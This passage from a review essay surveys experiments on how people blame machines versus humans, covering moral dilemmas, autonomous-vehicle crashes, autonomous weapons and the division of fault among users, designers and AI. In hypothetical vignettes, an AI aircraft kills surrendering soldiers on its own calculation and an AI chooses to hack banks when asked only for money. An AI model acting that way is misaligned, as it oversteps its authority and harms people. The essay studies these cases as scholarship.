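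This account explains the results for the AI adviser less well. A human doctor who makes the final decision can catch the AI's errors and explain the outcome to the family, yet the gap remained. Perhaps participants assumed that the doctor would follow the recommendation without much thought. The disapproval may also partly cause the beliefs, since someone appalled that an AI recommended a death may conclude that it is bad at its job.

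### Two claims that are too simple

In the rescue studies, when the two groups of victims differed only in size, participants penalised the android more than the human for saving fewer people. This supports the common claim that people want machines to be utilitarian, but only for such cases. When the larger group had caused the accident, participants wanted the android to save the innocent man. Across the experiments, the number of lives saved did not matter reliably more for robots than for humans. Innocence did seem to matter more for robots, though this depended on the statistical method.

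Kneer and Viehoff found that in scarce-resource cases, people wanted the AI to be less utilitarian than humans. This is stronger evidence against the claim that people want machines to be more utilitarian, since a preference for saving the innocent could coexist with that general wish. Myers and Everett's participants expected AI to give utilitarian advice, which is easy to mistake for wanting it to.

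Even in standard sacrificial dilemmas, whether people judge machines differently from humans can depend on how the machine looks. In an experiment with 624 people, *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* compared photographs of a human and four robots, some of which looked almost human in an unsettling way. Participants condemned utilitarian decisions less when the human or a pleasant-looking robot made them than when a "creepy" robot did. The creepy robots received more approval for refusing the sacrifice.

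The evidence also contradicts the claim that people dislike every decision a machine makes. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* argues that a general aversion should affect all of a machine's decisions equally, but people judged a machine no more harshly than a human for keeping a patient alive, refusing to medicate by force, or ending a life at the patient's demand. For rescuing the innocent, the pooled gap was 0.06 standard deviations, with an upper limit of about 0.14, so any penalty there must be small.

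This is a good argument about how people judge what machines choose, but it does not refute Bigman and Gray, who asked people whether machines should be allowed to decide.

Sundvall and colleagues propose a different rule, that people judge a robot more harshly than a human when it violates the most salient moral norm in the situation. This rule fits much of the evidence. Forced medication violates the patient's right to refuse. Withdrawing life support violates a presumption in favour of keeping people alive, unless the patient demands the withdrawal.

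It is hard to say which norm is salient before seeing the ratings. Sundvall and colleagues expected that, when the victims were equally culpable or equally innocent, rescuing a lone drunk fisherman would look worst, but participants judged the android most harshly for rescuing a lone innocent one. The drone strike is also a problem for the rule, because most people wanted the agent to launch, yet more people condemned the machine than the pilot for doing so. If researchers can choose the norm afterwards, for example by saying that the salient norm in the drone case was the one against killing a child, no result will count against the rule. A better test would have one group rate how bad each option is for a human to choose, then check whether the machine's extra penalty, measured in another group, rises with those ratings.

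## Deaths on the road

A self-driving car can kill someone in two ways. It may be unable to avoid hitting one of two people and have to choose which one to hit, much like the robot in the mine. Or it may fail to notice a pedestrian it could easily have avoided. Bonnefon and colleagues call machines that must resolve dilemmas "explicit" moral machines and machines whose mistakes can do harm "implicit" ones, and a self-driving car is both.

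In a dilemma, where somebody will die whatever the car does, people can disagree about whether it made the right choice. When an error causes the death, nobody defends the outcome, so people instead judge how badly the driver performed and whether anyone else should have prevented the crash. Dilemmas are probably rare on real roads, but they are what first interested moral psychologists in driverless cars.

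### Choosing who dies

The best-known study of these choices is the Moral Machine, an online survey published in 2018 that asked visitors whom a driverless car should spare when it was about to crash. According to Bonnefon and colleagues, the survey could cover nine possible priorities, which could be combined into millions of scenarios, only because it went viral and millions of people answered. Every question was about a driverless car, so the survey measured what people want from these cars but not whether they want anything different from a human driver.

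What people think a car should do may also differ from what they would accept for themselves. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016), Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan found that people approved of cars that would sacrifice a passenger to save more pedestrians, but would not want to buy one. The owner of an ordinary car never has to commit to such a sacrifice in advance. In a later review, the same researchers point out that if driverless cars are safer than human drivers, more people will die if buyers reject them because of how they settle dilemmas.

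In *Humans, machines, and double standards*, Mayer, Buchner and Bell (2023) compared moral judgements of crashes involving human drivers and autonomous vehicles. Their German-speaking participants saw sketches of a vehicle heading towards an obstacle and one, two or five pedestrians, with no time to brake. The vehicle either hit the obstacle, killing the person inside, or hit the pedestrians. Each participant rated 24 such crashes, all with a human driver or all with an autonomous vehicle, from 1 (very reprehensible) to 6 (very justifiable). These ratings are closer to judgements of wrongness than of blame because they concern the action rather than the agent, although they allow for degrees.

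In the first experiment, with 360 people, the human driver received an average rating of 3.64 and the autonomous vehicle 3.18. The second, with 755 people, added a vehicle controlled by an intelligent driving system called "Alina", which the stories then called only by its name. The table gives the average ratings from the second experiment.

| | Occupant dies, one pedestrian lives | Occupant dies, five pedestrians live | One pedestrian dies, occupant lives | Five pedestrians die, occupant lives |
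|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver | 3.79 | 4.18 | 3.12 | 2.47 |
| "Alina" | 3.50 | 4.00 | 2.84 | 2.08 |
| Autonomous vehicle | 3.24 | 3.71 | 2.62 | 1.91 |

The autonomous vehicle scored about half a point below the human driver in every column (d ≈ 0.6). Putting five people on the road instead of one raised the rating for sacrificing the occupant by similar amounts, 0.4 points for the human and 0.5 for the vehicle. So participants judged the machine more harshly whatever it did, but showed no sign of wanting it to be more utilitarian than a person.

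In the first experiment, the gap between human and vehicle was 0.65 points when the occupant died but only 0.26 when the pedestrians did. One possible reason is that people give a human driver extra credit for hitting the obstacle, because he gives up his own life while the vehicle gives up somebody else's. But in the second, larger experiment the two gaps were almost equal (0.51 and 0.54), and Mayer and colleagues concluded that any special credit for self-sacrifice was negligible.

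These results differ from those of the rescue studies, in which an android lost approval mainly for the less popular choices. Here the vehicle lost as much approval for sacrificing one person to save five as for doing the reverse. Perhaps participants didn't think any option was good. Even the human driver who died to save five averaged 4.18 out of 6, whereas most visitors to the Finnish website gave a robot lifeguard the highest rating for rescuing the innocent fisherman. The half-point loss may also reflect a dislike of machines making such decisions at all, which Bigman and Gray found in their driving study before the program had done anything.

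Naming the vehicle Alina and calling it "intelligent" closed nearly half of the gap. Mayer and colleagues can't say which of these made the difference, or whether participants thought of Alina as more capable or as more like a person. They also cite earlier studies in which people wanted human drivers and driverless cars to make similar choices. As in the mine dilemma, people seem to apply much the same norms to both but still judge the machine more harshly once it has acted.

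### One driver makes a mistake

In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021) asked participants to judge drivers' errors in five or six stories, each ending in a crash. The driver was a human for some participants and a machine for others. Some situations were simple and others complex. The second study also included novel situations, such as having to cross the central line illegally to get past a stationary vehicle. One might expect people to excuse a machine in novel situations, where computers tend to struggle, and a human in complex ones that require fast reactions.

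People blamed the machine more overall in both studies (198 and 317 participants), although the second was inconclusive about simple situations. The reported statistics imply a difference of 5 to 6 points on a 100-point scale (d of about 0.3). The situation affected blame much more. In the second study, drivers averaged 73 points of blame for mistakes in simple situations, 61 in novel ones and 47 in complex ones.

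The same participants thought the situations were harder for a machine than for a human, and they were more likely to expect the machine to make a mistake. Since people blamed drivers less in difficult situations, this should have reduced the blame on the machine, but participants still blamed it more than the human.

The stories did not say that anyone died. This may not matter much, because *Who is to blame for crashes involving autonomous vehicles*, a study with 396 participants, found that the severity of a crash did not change how blame varied with the type of vehicle. *Judging Autonomous Vehicles* (Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2022) reviews a study by Liu, Du and Xu in which participants considered a crash more serious when a self-driving car caused it, even if the injury was fatal. Participants also held the automated system more responsible even when a third party had caused the crash.

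Rachlinski and Wistrich tested whether judges share this tendency by giving 967 trial judges, nearly all of them American, a story about a taxi that hits a pedestrian. Glare from a mirrored building had fooled either the driver or the sensors of a self-driving taxi. The judges read that the two kinds of taxi have similar accident rates. In one version, the pedestrian was jaywalking and had glanced at her phone, and the judges divided the fault between her and the taxi. They assigned more of it to the taxi when it drove itself.

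In the other version, the taxi company had accepted full liability, and the judges only had to set compensation for pain and suffering. They awarded more when the taxi drove itself, although the injuries were identical. This result is harder to defend than the first, since a concussion is no more painful when a computer causes it. The defendant was the same company in every version, so a general dislike of companies can't easily explain either result.

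Newer experiments suggest that people blame machines more than humans only in some situations. In *Should AI be allowed to break the law*, Zhang, Marcinkiewicz and colleagues (2026) described drivers crossing the white line in the middle of the road, for example to avoid a pedestrian or overtake a cyclist. The human driver was a professional with an impeccable safety record, and the autonomous system had an equivalent record. Some stories ended in a collision with minor injuries and others in a near miss. Participants blamed the autonomous system more than the human when crossing the line was illegal, but when it was legal, they did so only in emergencies.

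Zhang and colleagues suspect that in an emergency the decision to swerve needs no justification, so people judge how well the driver carried it out and expect a machine to do it better. This explanation is speculative, and the experiments were fairly small (129 people for the legal manoeuvre and 152 for the illegal one). The outcome had a clearer effect on blame. A driver who crossed the line illegally averaged 5.5 points of blame out of 10 after a collision and 2.9 after a near miss.

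### Two drivers make a mistake

In the cars most people can buy today, a human and a machine share the driving. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) reported five studies of such cars, in which people blamed the machine less than the human. This seems to contradict the paper by Franklin and colleagues, which Awad also worked on.

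Each car in these studies has a primary driver, who controls the car, and a secondary driver, who monitors the first and can take over. Either can be a human or a machine. In a "missed intervention", the primary driver stays on course towards a pedestrian and the secondary driver fails to swerve, so both have erred and the pedestrian dies. In a "bad intervention", the primary driver is correctly staying on course when the secondary driver swerves into a pedestrian, so only the secondary driver has erred. Participants rated both drivers from 0 to 100. For a machine driver, they rated either the car or the company that made it. The first three studies combined ratings of blame with ratings of how far each driver had caused the death.

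When only one driver erred, people blamed that driver far more than the other, and whether the driver at fault was the human or the machine made no reliable difference. When both erred, people blamed the human more than the machine. The table shows by how much.

| Study | Participants analysed | What both drivers failed to do | Extra points for the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | Swerve and save the pedestrian | 16.9 |
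| 2 | 382 | The same | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 | Swerve away from five people and kill one | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375 | Save the pedestrian, told as a news story | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000 | The same, with a representative US sample | 2.6 |

Awad, Levine and colleagues describe the fifth study (last row) as a successful replication. Participants did reliably blame the human more, but the margin of error puts the difference between about 1 and 4 points. The fourth study, which used the same kind of news story with online volunteers, found a difference four times as large. The direction of the result therefore seems secure, at least in the United States, but the difference among the general public is small.

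The third study shows how much the distinction between choices and errors matters to people. It used the same cars and drivers as the second study, but every option killed someone. In the bad interventions of the first two studies, the driver who erred got about 60 points more than the one who did not. In the third, a driver who steered into five people instead of leaving the car on course towards one got only 12 points more. Participants apparently didn't see the worse choice in a dilemma as the same kind of mistake as hitting a pedestrian who could have been avoided.

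### How both findings can be true

Franklin and colleagues asked about a driver with sole control of the car. Awad, Levine and colleagues found a difference in blame only when a human and a machine had both failed. The two findings are compatible, because people could blame a machine more than a human when each crashes alone, and less when both fail in the same crash. Bonnefon and colleagues therefore accept both, and add that nobody yet knows why the difference reverses.

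The second shared-control study shows part of the reversal. A machine that drove alone and hit the pedestrian received an average of 75.6 points of blame. It averaged 59.5 for the same failure when a human was monitoring it, and 48.5 when it was monitoring a human. People were evidently quite willing to blame a machine, but less willing when a human had failed too.

A machine's blame doesn't fall simply because it shares the failure with another culprit. In the first study, a machine that failed alongside another machine received an average blame rating of 68, compared with 57 or 53 alongside a human, depending on its role. Participants also weren't dividing up a fixed amount of blame, since their ratings for the human and the machine in a shared car added up to well over 100.

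Differences in method may partly explain the reversal. Franklin and colleagues' participants each judged only one driver, whereas participants in the shared-control studies rated both the human and the machine in the same crash. Rating both could make the human seem the more natural one to blame. The bad interventions are some evidence against this explanation, because participants rated both drivers there too and blamed an erring machine about as much as an erring human. A better test would describe a crash in which both failed and ask each participant about only one of them.

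Neglecting to supervise the machine seems unlikely to explain why people blame the human more, because the human also got more blame when the machine was supervising. It also seems unlikely that people excuse the machine as the weaker driver. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), an earlier version of the same paper, participants rated the human and the machine as equally competent, whether they answered before or after reading about the crash.

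*People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver* (Society for Risk Analysis, 2021) describes research on semi-automated cars in which people blamed the automation and its manufacturer more than the driver. The research appears to be Liu and Du's, which Rachlinski and Wistrich summarise as comparing crashes caused by a human with crashes caused by automation. If so, only one party was at fault in each crash. The result would then conflict with the shared-control studies' finding that people assign equal blame for a single error whether the human or the machine makes it, but not with their finding that people blame the machine less when both err.

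The extra blame for human drivers may also be unfair. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues point out in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* (2022) that partially automated cars often require a driver to take over immediately when the automation fails, which people find difficult. Rachlinski and Wistrich cite an estimate that drivers can need as much as 40 seconds to take over.

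The two findings have raised opposite worries about the courts. Awad, Levine and colleagues fear that juries will be too easy on manufacturers when a driver has also erred, leaving them with little reason to improve their cars. Rachlinski and Wistrich fear that judges will be too hard on the makers of fully driverless cars and so delay a safer technology. Both could happen, since the first worry is about cars with a driver and the second is about cars without one. But a difference of 2 or 3 points in a representative sample is weak evidence for the first prediction, whereas the judges were at least dividing fault in something like a real case.

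### Real deaths and driverless taxis

Two well-known fatal crashes of this kind happened before the shared-control studies appeared in 2020. In May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot hit a tractor-trailer, killing the Tesla's driver. Tesla said neither Autopilot nor the driver had detected the trailer's white side against a bright sky. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. A few seconds before the crash, the car's software determined that braking was needed, but the car did not brake, and the back-up driver braked too late.

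In both crashes the human and the machine had both failed, and the press concentrated on the human. Reporters spread a rumour that the Tesla driver had been watching a Harry Potter film, but there turned out to be no evidence for it. After the Uber crash they wrote about how distracted the back-up driver had been. A county prosecutor cleared Uber of criminal charges, and in 2020 CNN reported that the back-up driver had been charged.

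Awad, Levine and colleagues take these reactions as a sign that their results hold outside the laboratory. But two crashes are weak evidence, and people have good reason to blame a driver who isn't watching the road, whether or not a machine is involved. Rachlinski and Wistrich also describe an experiment based on a crash like Uber's, in which only a bare majority thought the distracted driver should bear full legal responsibility.

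A driverless taxi has no back-up driver to blame. If the experiments are a good guide, people would probably react to a death caused by such a taxi more like they reacted to the machines that acted alone in Franklin and colleagues' research. The study with 396 participants also supports this, since people placed little blame on the users of fully autonomous vehicles and a lot on manufacturers and the government.

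Most of these participants answered before driverless taxis became common, and it is unclear whether riding in one changes whom people blame. Zhang and colleagues' results, from people in the United Kingdom, suggest that the harsher standard for machines has not simply faded with time. They also found that reading about an autonomous car's manoeuvres could raise or lower people's general acceptance of the technology, depending on how the stories ended. This is weak evidence about the effect of riding on blame, because the study measured acceptance for this question and participants read nine stories rather than using a driverless taxi every week.

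In interviews for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026), one passenger felt responsible for a possible accident because it "would not have happened if I had not chosen to take this ride". Some felt more obliged to watch the road than they would with a human driver. Riding in robotaxis might therefore lead passengers to place some of the blame for an accident on themselves. Others felt safer without a human driver, and some still objected to giving a machine control over human life.

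Rachlinski and Wistrich describe a driving-simulator experiment by Waytz, Heafner and Epley in which another car clearly caused a crash. Participants who had been driving themselves blamed the other car, but those who had been using the autonomous system blamed the system. Being in the vehicle evidently did not make them more forgiving of it, although a short simulator session is weak evidence of the effect of long use.

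Professionals may see their own responsibility differently from taxi passengers. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) asked 34 fire-service staff who would be most responsible if an autonomous ambulance crashed. For a non-emergency journey, 21 chose the crew on board, even though the vehicle drives itself, 8 chose the driving system or its manufacturer, and 5 chose the crew's organisation. The answers for emergency journeys were almost the same. With so few respondents, these proportions are very uncertain. To find out whether experience changes how people assign blame, researchers would need to ask regular passengers of driverless taxis and people who have never used one about the same fatal crash, and preferably question the second group again after they had started using them.

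## How blame is divided among machines, users, commanders and designers

People can blame the manufacturer when a driverless taxi kills somebody, but if a sufficiently independent machine kills, it might be unfair to blame anybody. In *Killer Robots*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007) describes an aircraft controlled by an advanced AI that bombs enemy soldiers who have put down their weapons and are trying to surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned or mistaken them for someone else. It might have calculated, for instance, that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, and Sparrow asks who should face trial when an AI does it.

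Sparrow considers the programmers first. They are responsible if they were negligent, but they may have warned the military that the system could attack the wrong people. And if the system learns from experience, it may make choices that they could neither predict nor control. He compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

The officer who sent the aircraft is a more natural person to blame. Someone who orders artillery fire accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place, and is responsible if one does. Sparrow accepts this reasoning for weapons that are merely unreliable. But if the aircraft itself chooses its targets, the officer did not control the choice, and punishing him would be unjust.

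Sparrow argues that the last candidate, the machine itself, can be responsible for a crime only if it can be punished, and that punishment has to involve suffering. Destroying the aircraft would not punish it if it felt nothing. A machine that could suffer as a person does would count morally as a person, so sending it to war would no longer spare anyone. He compares the machines now in prospect to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control fully but too young to deserve punishment for what they do.

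The result is a responsibility gap, in which a harm seems to call for blame but it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias had already described such gaps for machines that learn. The argument depends on the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. Sparrow concludes that using these weapons would be unethical because a just war requires that someone can answer for each death. Whether a responsibility gap justifies human control is disputed.

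Sparrow's argument is most persuasive when everyone involved was careful. An officer who knows that a weapon sometimes attacks people who are surrendering, and sends it anyway, seems responsible for taking that risk even though he did not choose the target. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, also rejects Sparrow's conclusion and argues that the military chain of command offers a way to assign responsibility for what such weapons do. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, trace much of the dispute to an older one about how far responsibility depends on "reactive attitudes", feelings such as resentment and gratitude.

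Another philosopher, John Danaher, thinks that people who see a harm want to punish somebody for it. If nobody deserves punishment, this creates a retribution gap between what people want and what they can justly have. They might then punish the wrong person or lose trust in the law, and a company might encourage them to blame its robot. Kraaijeveld (2019), in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, replies that a desire for retribution does not justify punishing anyone when nobody deserves it. That seems right, but an unjustified desire can still do damage. Experiments can show whom people blame for the bombing, but not whether anyone deserves blame.

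### A war crime judged in three countries

Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, turned Sparrow's case into a vignette experiment. General Smith sends an aircraft to attack an enemy metal factory, and its pilot bombs a column of surrendering soldiers, killing them all. Some participants read that the pilot was Woods, an experienced human, and others that it was EMEX2, an AI system that could make its own decisions. The analysis included 307 people (103 in the United States, 87 in Japan and 117 in Germany), who rated how wrong the bombing was and how morally responsible the pilot and the general were, on scales from 1 to 7.

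Participants thought the bombing was about equally wrong whether EMEX2 or Woods carried it out. But they held EMEX2 less responsible than Woods, and they held the general more responsible for sending EMEX2 than for sending Woods. The table gives each difference as Cohen's d.

| Country | Extra responsibility for the human pilot | Extra responsibility for the general who sent the machine |
|---|---|---|
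| United States | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Japan | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Germany | 1.22 | 0.73 |

EMEX2's average rating was still above the midpoint of the scale in the United States and Germany, and not reliably different from the midpoint in Japan. Many of these participants evidently did not resist the idea of a morally responsible machine, although Sparrow had assumed that people would. The averages may hide some disagreement. In the drone strike studies, between a quarter and a half of participants refused to treat the machine as a moral agent. Participants here who shared that view could have chosen 1 while others chose 6 or 7.

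The general's ratings changed more noticeably. In the United States and Germany, his average was clearly above the midpoint when he had sent EMEX2, but not when he had sent Woods. Kneer and Christen also averaged the ratings for the pilot and the general, and found no reliable difference between the human team and the team with a machine. People seem to have shifted responsibility from EMEX2 to the general. With about 150 people judging each team, the margin of error on that comparison is a little over 0.2 standard deviations, so some of the responsibility taken off EMEX2 may not have been assigned to the general.

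People held General Smith less responsible for sending EMEX2 than they held Woods for dropping the bombs himself, but more responsible than a general who sent a human pilot. Kneer and Christen conclude that people partly excuse humans higher up the chain of command when they work with a machine, but this holds only for the first comparison. They see a parallel in *Hiding Behind Machines*, in which Feier and colleagues found that superiors escaped punishment more easily after delegating a task to a machine than to a person. The two results seem to conflict, since people held Smith more responsible when he delegated to a machine.

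The experiment supports Danaher's claim that people will look for someone to hold responsible, though Kneer and Christen did not ask whether participants wanted anyone punished. It does not settle whether the general deserved blame. If Sparrow is right, participants blamed him for a choice he did not control. But they may equally have thought it reckless to send such a machine into battle at all, in which case they saw no gap in responsibility.

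### Mentioning the engineers

General Smith gave the aircraft its mission, but someone else designed how it makes decisions. Chen and Xie tested whether people judge a machine differently when reminded of its designers. In August 2025 they gave each of 1,002 US adults one of four versions of the mine dilemma. The first had a repairman at the switch, and the second had a robot. The third added that the company's engineers had programmed the robot. The fourth used the same story as the third, but participants judged whether the engineers could permissibly program the robot to divert the train towards the single miner, and whether they should.

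| Whom participants judged | Diverting the train is permissible | The train should be diverted |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Robot, with its engineers mentioned | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| Engineers programming the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

The four groups differed by more than chance would easily explain, both on permissibility (p = 0.034) and on what should happen (p = 0.006). A p-value is the probability of seeing differences at least this large if the groups did not really differ, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. The next table compares the groups two at a time, in percentage points.

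| Comparison | Permissible | Should |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman compared with robot | +0.1 (p = 0.988) | −5.6 (p = 0.143) |
| Robot with engineers mentioned, compared with robot | −9.2 (p = 0.029) | −10.4 (p = 0.008) |
| Engineers compared with robot | −8.1 (p = 0.053) | −13.4 (p = 0.001) |
| Robot with engineers mentioned, compared with repairman | −9.3 (p = 0.027) | −4.8 (p = 0.233) |
| Engineers compared with repairman | −8.2 (p = 0.050) | −7.8 (p = 0.058) |

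The strongest result is that fewer people wanted the engineers to program the sacrifice than wanted the robot to make it. The evidence that people hold engineers to a stricter standard than the repairman is weaker, since both of those comparisons are borderline. However, each of these results uses only a small part of the data. Across both groups that read about the engineers, support was about 9 points lower on both questions than across the two groups that did not, with a margin of error of about 6 points. Chen and Xie did not plan that comparison, but it suggests that mentioning the engineers has a real effect.

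It made little difference whether participants then judged the robot or the engineers. The two groups were about one point apart on permissibility and three points apart on what should happen. People therefore do not seem to reserve a special standard for questions about designers. Hearing that the robot had designers was enough to make them less willing to accept the sacrifice from the robot itself.

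Chen and Xie offer two explanations. The first is that programming a robot to sacrifice one person turns a tragic exception into a rule for every similar case, and people who could accept one such decision might not accept a policy. The second is that people object to delegation itself, and think nobody should give a machine this job, whatever its instructions.

Participants' written comments give some support to the second explanation. Chen and Xie had a language model sort the comments by theme, and 7.6% of those who read about the plain robot objected to a robot making life-or-death decisions. This rose to 12.4% when the story mentioned the engineers, but was only 5.6% among those who judged the engineers, even though the engineers had delegated the decision. The plain robot also had the job of deciding, and people accepted the sacrifice from it as readily as from the repairman, so if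 delegation is what people object to, they apparently need to be reminded that someone delegated the decision.

The standing-rule explanation also has a problem. The rule should bother people most when they judge the engineers, who make it, yet permissibility was no lower in that group. A third possibility is that engineers have time to think, which Chen and Xie suggest as a reason people might judge them more strictly. The repairman has seconds to choose between two bad options, whereas the engineers could have fitted an alarm that warned the miner. To separate these explanations, a researcher could test a scenario in which engineers steer the robot remotely, once, during the emergency. This would remove the standing rule and the extra time, but participants would still see that engineers were involved.

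The experiment also found that 89 of the 333 participants who called diverting the train impermissible said that it should happen anyway. Chen and Xie suggest that in a tragic dilemma the duty to save lives may outweigh the rule against killing, even though the rule still applies. The study did not ask about blame, and these answers give reason to doubt that everyone who called the engineers' choice impermissible would blame them for it.

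### Three targets for a designer

Chen and Xie use these results to ask what designers should aim for when they try to make a machine act on human values. They distinguish three targets:

- the norms for a human in the same situation;
- the norms for an AI in that situation;
- the norms for people who program an AI to act in that situation.

Most earlier research compared only people's judgments of humans and of robots. A designer who follows the judgments of robots might build one that people approve of until they learn that somebody programmed it to behave that way. In the mine dilemma, learning this would lower the share who wanted the sacrifice from about 79% to 68%.

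A designer who followed majority opinion would program a mine robot the same way whichever of the three sets of norms they targeted, since about two-thirds of people or more wanted the sacrifice in every version. The three targets would conflict only where opinion is more evenly divided. If 55% of people wanted an AI to sacrifice someone and mentioning its engineers lowered support by 10 points, the majority would change sides. Chen and Xie regard the choice of target as a moral question, and a survey of the three sets of norms could not answer it alone.

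The finding may also apply less well to current AI. Participants read that engineers had "programmed" the robot, which may suggest that someone deliberately wrote code specifying whom to kill. Developers train modern systems on data and often cannot predict what a system will do in a particular case. People might judge developers less severely because no engineer chose the death, or more severely because the company released a machine it did not fully understand.

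### Is there a fixed amount of blame?

If people had a fixed amount of blame to give out, every point they gave to a machine would leave one less for a human. The averages in Kneer and Christen's experiment look a little like this. So do the results of Meier and colleagues' third study of humans and machines that contribute separately to the same harm. The more blame participants gave to one, the less they gave to the other, a pattern Meier and colleagues call compensatory.

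The pattern was the same for humans and machines. This fits the null results of Meier and colleagues' first two studies but seems to conflict with Kneer and Christen, whose participants held a machine much less responsible than a human for the same war crime. One likely reason is that nobody gave orders in Meier and colleagues' stories. When a subordinate cannot be held fully responsible for a crime, people can blame the superior, but two agents who act separately do not have that relationship. Studies of this size could also easily miss a small difference.

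Blame can be compensatory without adding up to a fixed total. One party's blame might fall by 5 points when another's rises by 20. Participants in the shared driving studies, for example, were not dividing a fixed total. Whether the total looks fixed can depend on how researchers ask about blame, which matters for claims that companies could use AI as a scapegoat.

In 2020, Stanford Medical Center left nearly all of its more than 1,300 resident physicians out of the first round of COVID-19 vaccinations, and its leaders blamed a "very complex" algorithm. In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, Joo used this and other real incidents to test whether people who see more of a mind in an AI blame it more and blame the humans less. In the first study, 180 people each read three stories and divided 100% of the responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. They also rated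 how much of a mind they saw in the AI on a seven-point scale. For each extra point on that scale, they gave the AI about 4 percentage points more responsibility and the company about 3 points less.

When participants divide 100% of the blame, giving more to the AI means giving less to someone else, so Joo's second study had 163 participants rate each party separately. Those who read about an AI with a name, a dog and a favourite film blamed it more than others blamed the same AI without these details. They did not blame the company or the programmer any less, and if anything blamed the humans slightly more. In a third study, 101 people again divided up 100% of the blame. Some blame again shifted from the company to the AI, but the shift was not statistically significant in the usual two-sided test.

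The company received more of the blame than the AI throughout. There is little evidence that giving an AI a personality protects the company behind it, except where people have to divide a fixed total of blame. That exception could matter in court, because juries in many places have to divide fault into percentages.

### Who gave the order

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, varied what a human and an AI told each other to do. Their stories are about hacking bank accounts and nobody dies, but the design is useful because the human and the AI can swap roles. Participants rated each one's blame separately from 0 to 100, and the table gives the averages.

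| What happens | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| The human tells the AI to hack banks, and it does | 87 | 47 |
| The AI tells the human to hack banks, and he does | 87 | 57 |
| The human asks the AI for money, and it decides to hack banks | 50 | 74 |
| The AI tells the human to get money, and he decides to hack banks | 94 | 26 |

A human who hacked banks on instruction got 40 points more blame than an AI that did the same. When the hacker had chosen the method, the gap was 20 points. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people may have thought the AI had less freedom to refuse an order, which would explain why the gap was smaller when nobody had ordered the crime. Part of the gap may also come from participants who don't think an AI can deserve any blame. In some of the mine studies, a third of participants disqualified the robot. If a third of participants here gave the obedient AI zero, the rest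 gave it about 71 on average, and the gap among them would be 16 points.

Carro and Lagnado recruited the participants for the swapped stories separately, and those participants were about seven years older on average than the others. These differences are unlikely to explain a gap as large as 40 points.

General Smith ordered an attack on a factory, not on prisoners, so he resembles the user who asked only for money. That user got 50 points of blame for a crime he had not requested, compared with 87 when the user ordered it. People seem to blame humans partly for what they ask a machine to do and partly for using it at all. In *Folk Understanding of Artificial Moral Agency*, a meta-analysis of psychological experiments, Noh (2025) similarly concludes that when people hold an AI responsible, they also hold its users, programmers and manufacturers responsible, even if they don't think those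 people did anything wrong.

In a further study, Carro and Lagnado added the AI's developer to the scenario. In one version, the developer's tests had shown that the system could attack banks, but the developer released it anyway to beat competitors. In the other, the developer had skipped the tests. Participants saw the developer as a major cause of the harm and judged the two failures about equally. Adding the developer lowered their ratings of the user, especially the user who had only asked for money, but hardly changed their ratings of the AI.

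Carro and Lagnado infer that adding a human to the story changes only how people judge the other humans. But adding a machine had a similar effect on the user. When the researchers described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out, blame for the user who had asked for money fell from 50 to 28, even though the user had done the same thing. A company that wanted to protect its customers from blame might therefore do better to describe its product as a chain of components than to give it human traits such as a name and a hobby, although that comparison again relies on separately recruited samples.

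### When the law removes the machine

Courts cannot find an AI at fault, because the law does not treat it as a person. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* examines how jurors might reassign the blame they would have given it. Its 199 US participants each judged two cases of accidental, non-lethal harm, such as a scam that used a cloned voice and an AI that deleted a business's data. They first divided fault among the victim, the AI's user, the company that deployed the AI, and the AI itself. Then they learned that the AI could not legally be at fault, and divided the fault again among the other three.

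At first, 36% of participants gave the AI a share of the fault in at least one case. That is fewer than the high ratings for EMEX2 might suggest, but these participants had training in the legal concept of fault, and any share they gave the AI reduced someone else's.

How often blame "leaked" from the AI to the user or the victim depends on how one thinks the AI's share should be redistributed. Suppose a juror gives the victim 10%, the company 40%, the user 35% and the AI 15%. If a company answers for its AI as an employer answers for an employee, the company's share should rise to 55% once the AI is removed. By this standard, some of the AI's blame leaked in 73% of the cases in which a participant had blamed the AI. But a juror might instead scale up the other three shares in proportion, to about 12%, 47% and 41%. By that standard, blame leaked in only 27% of cases.

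The second figure is the better measure of whether people favour the company, since scaling up favours nobody. One juror who began with the shares above ended with 25% for the victim, 30% for the company and 45% for the user, and so found the company less at fault once its AI was excluded. Some of these changes may just be inconsistency, but it's unclear how much, because no comparison group divided the fault twice with the AI still included.

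Shifting blame from a machine to the victim can reduce the victim's compensation. Under the simplest American rule, a victim who is 25% at fault loses a quarter of the compensation, and under the strictest rule, a victim with any fault at all gets nothing. If relatives sued over a death that an AI helped to cause, and jurors shifted some of the AI's blame to the victim, the family could receive less money. Nobody has yet tested for this shift in blame with a lethal case.

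### The moral crumple zone

Sparrow worried that there would be nobody to blame fairly. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how people may instead blame someone unfairly. Elish studied well-known accidents involving automated systems, and the press coverage of them, and found that responsibility can fall on a human who had little control over what the system did. The name comes from the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator, according to a course description from EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography.

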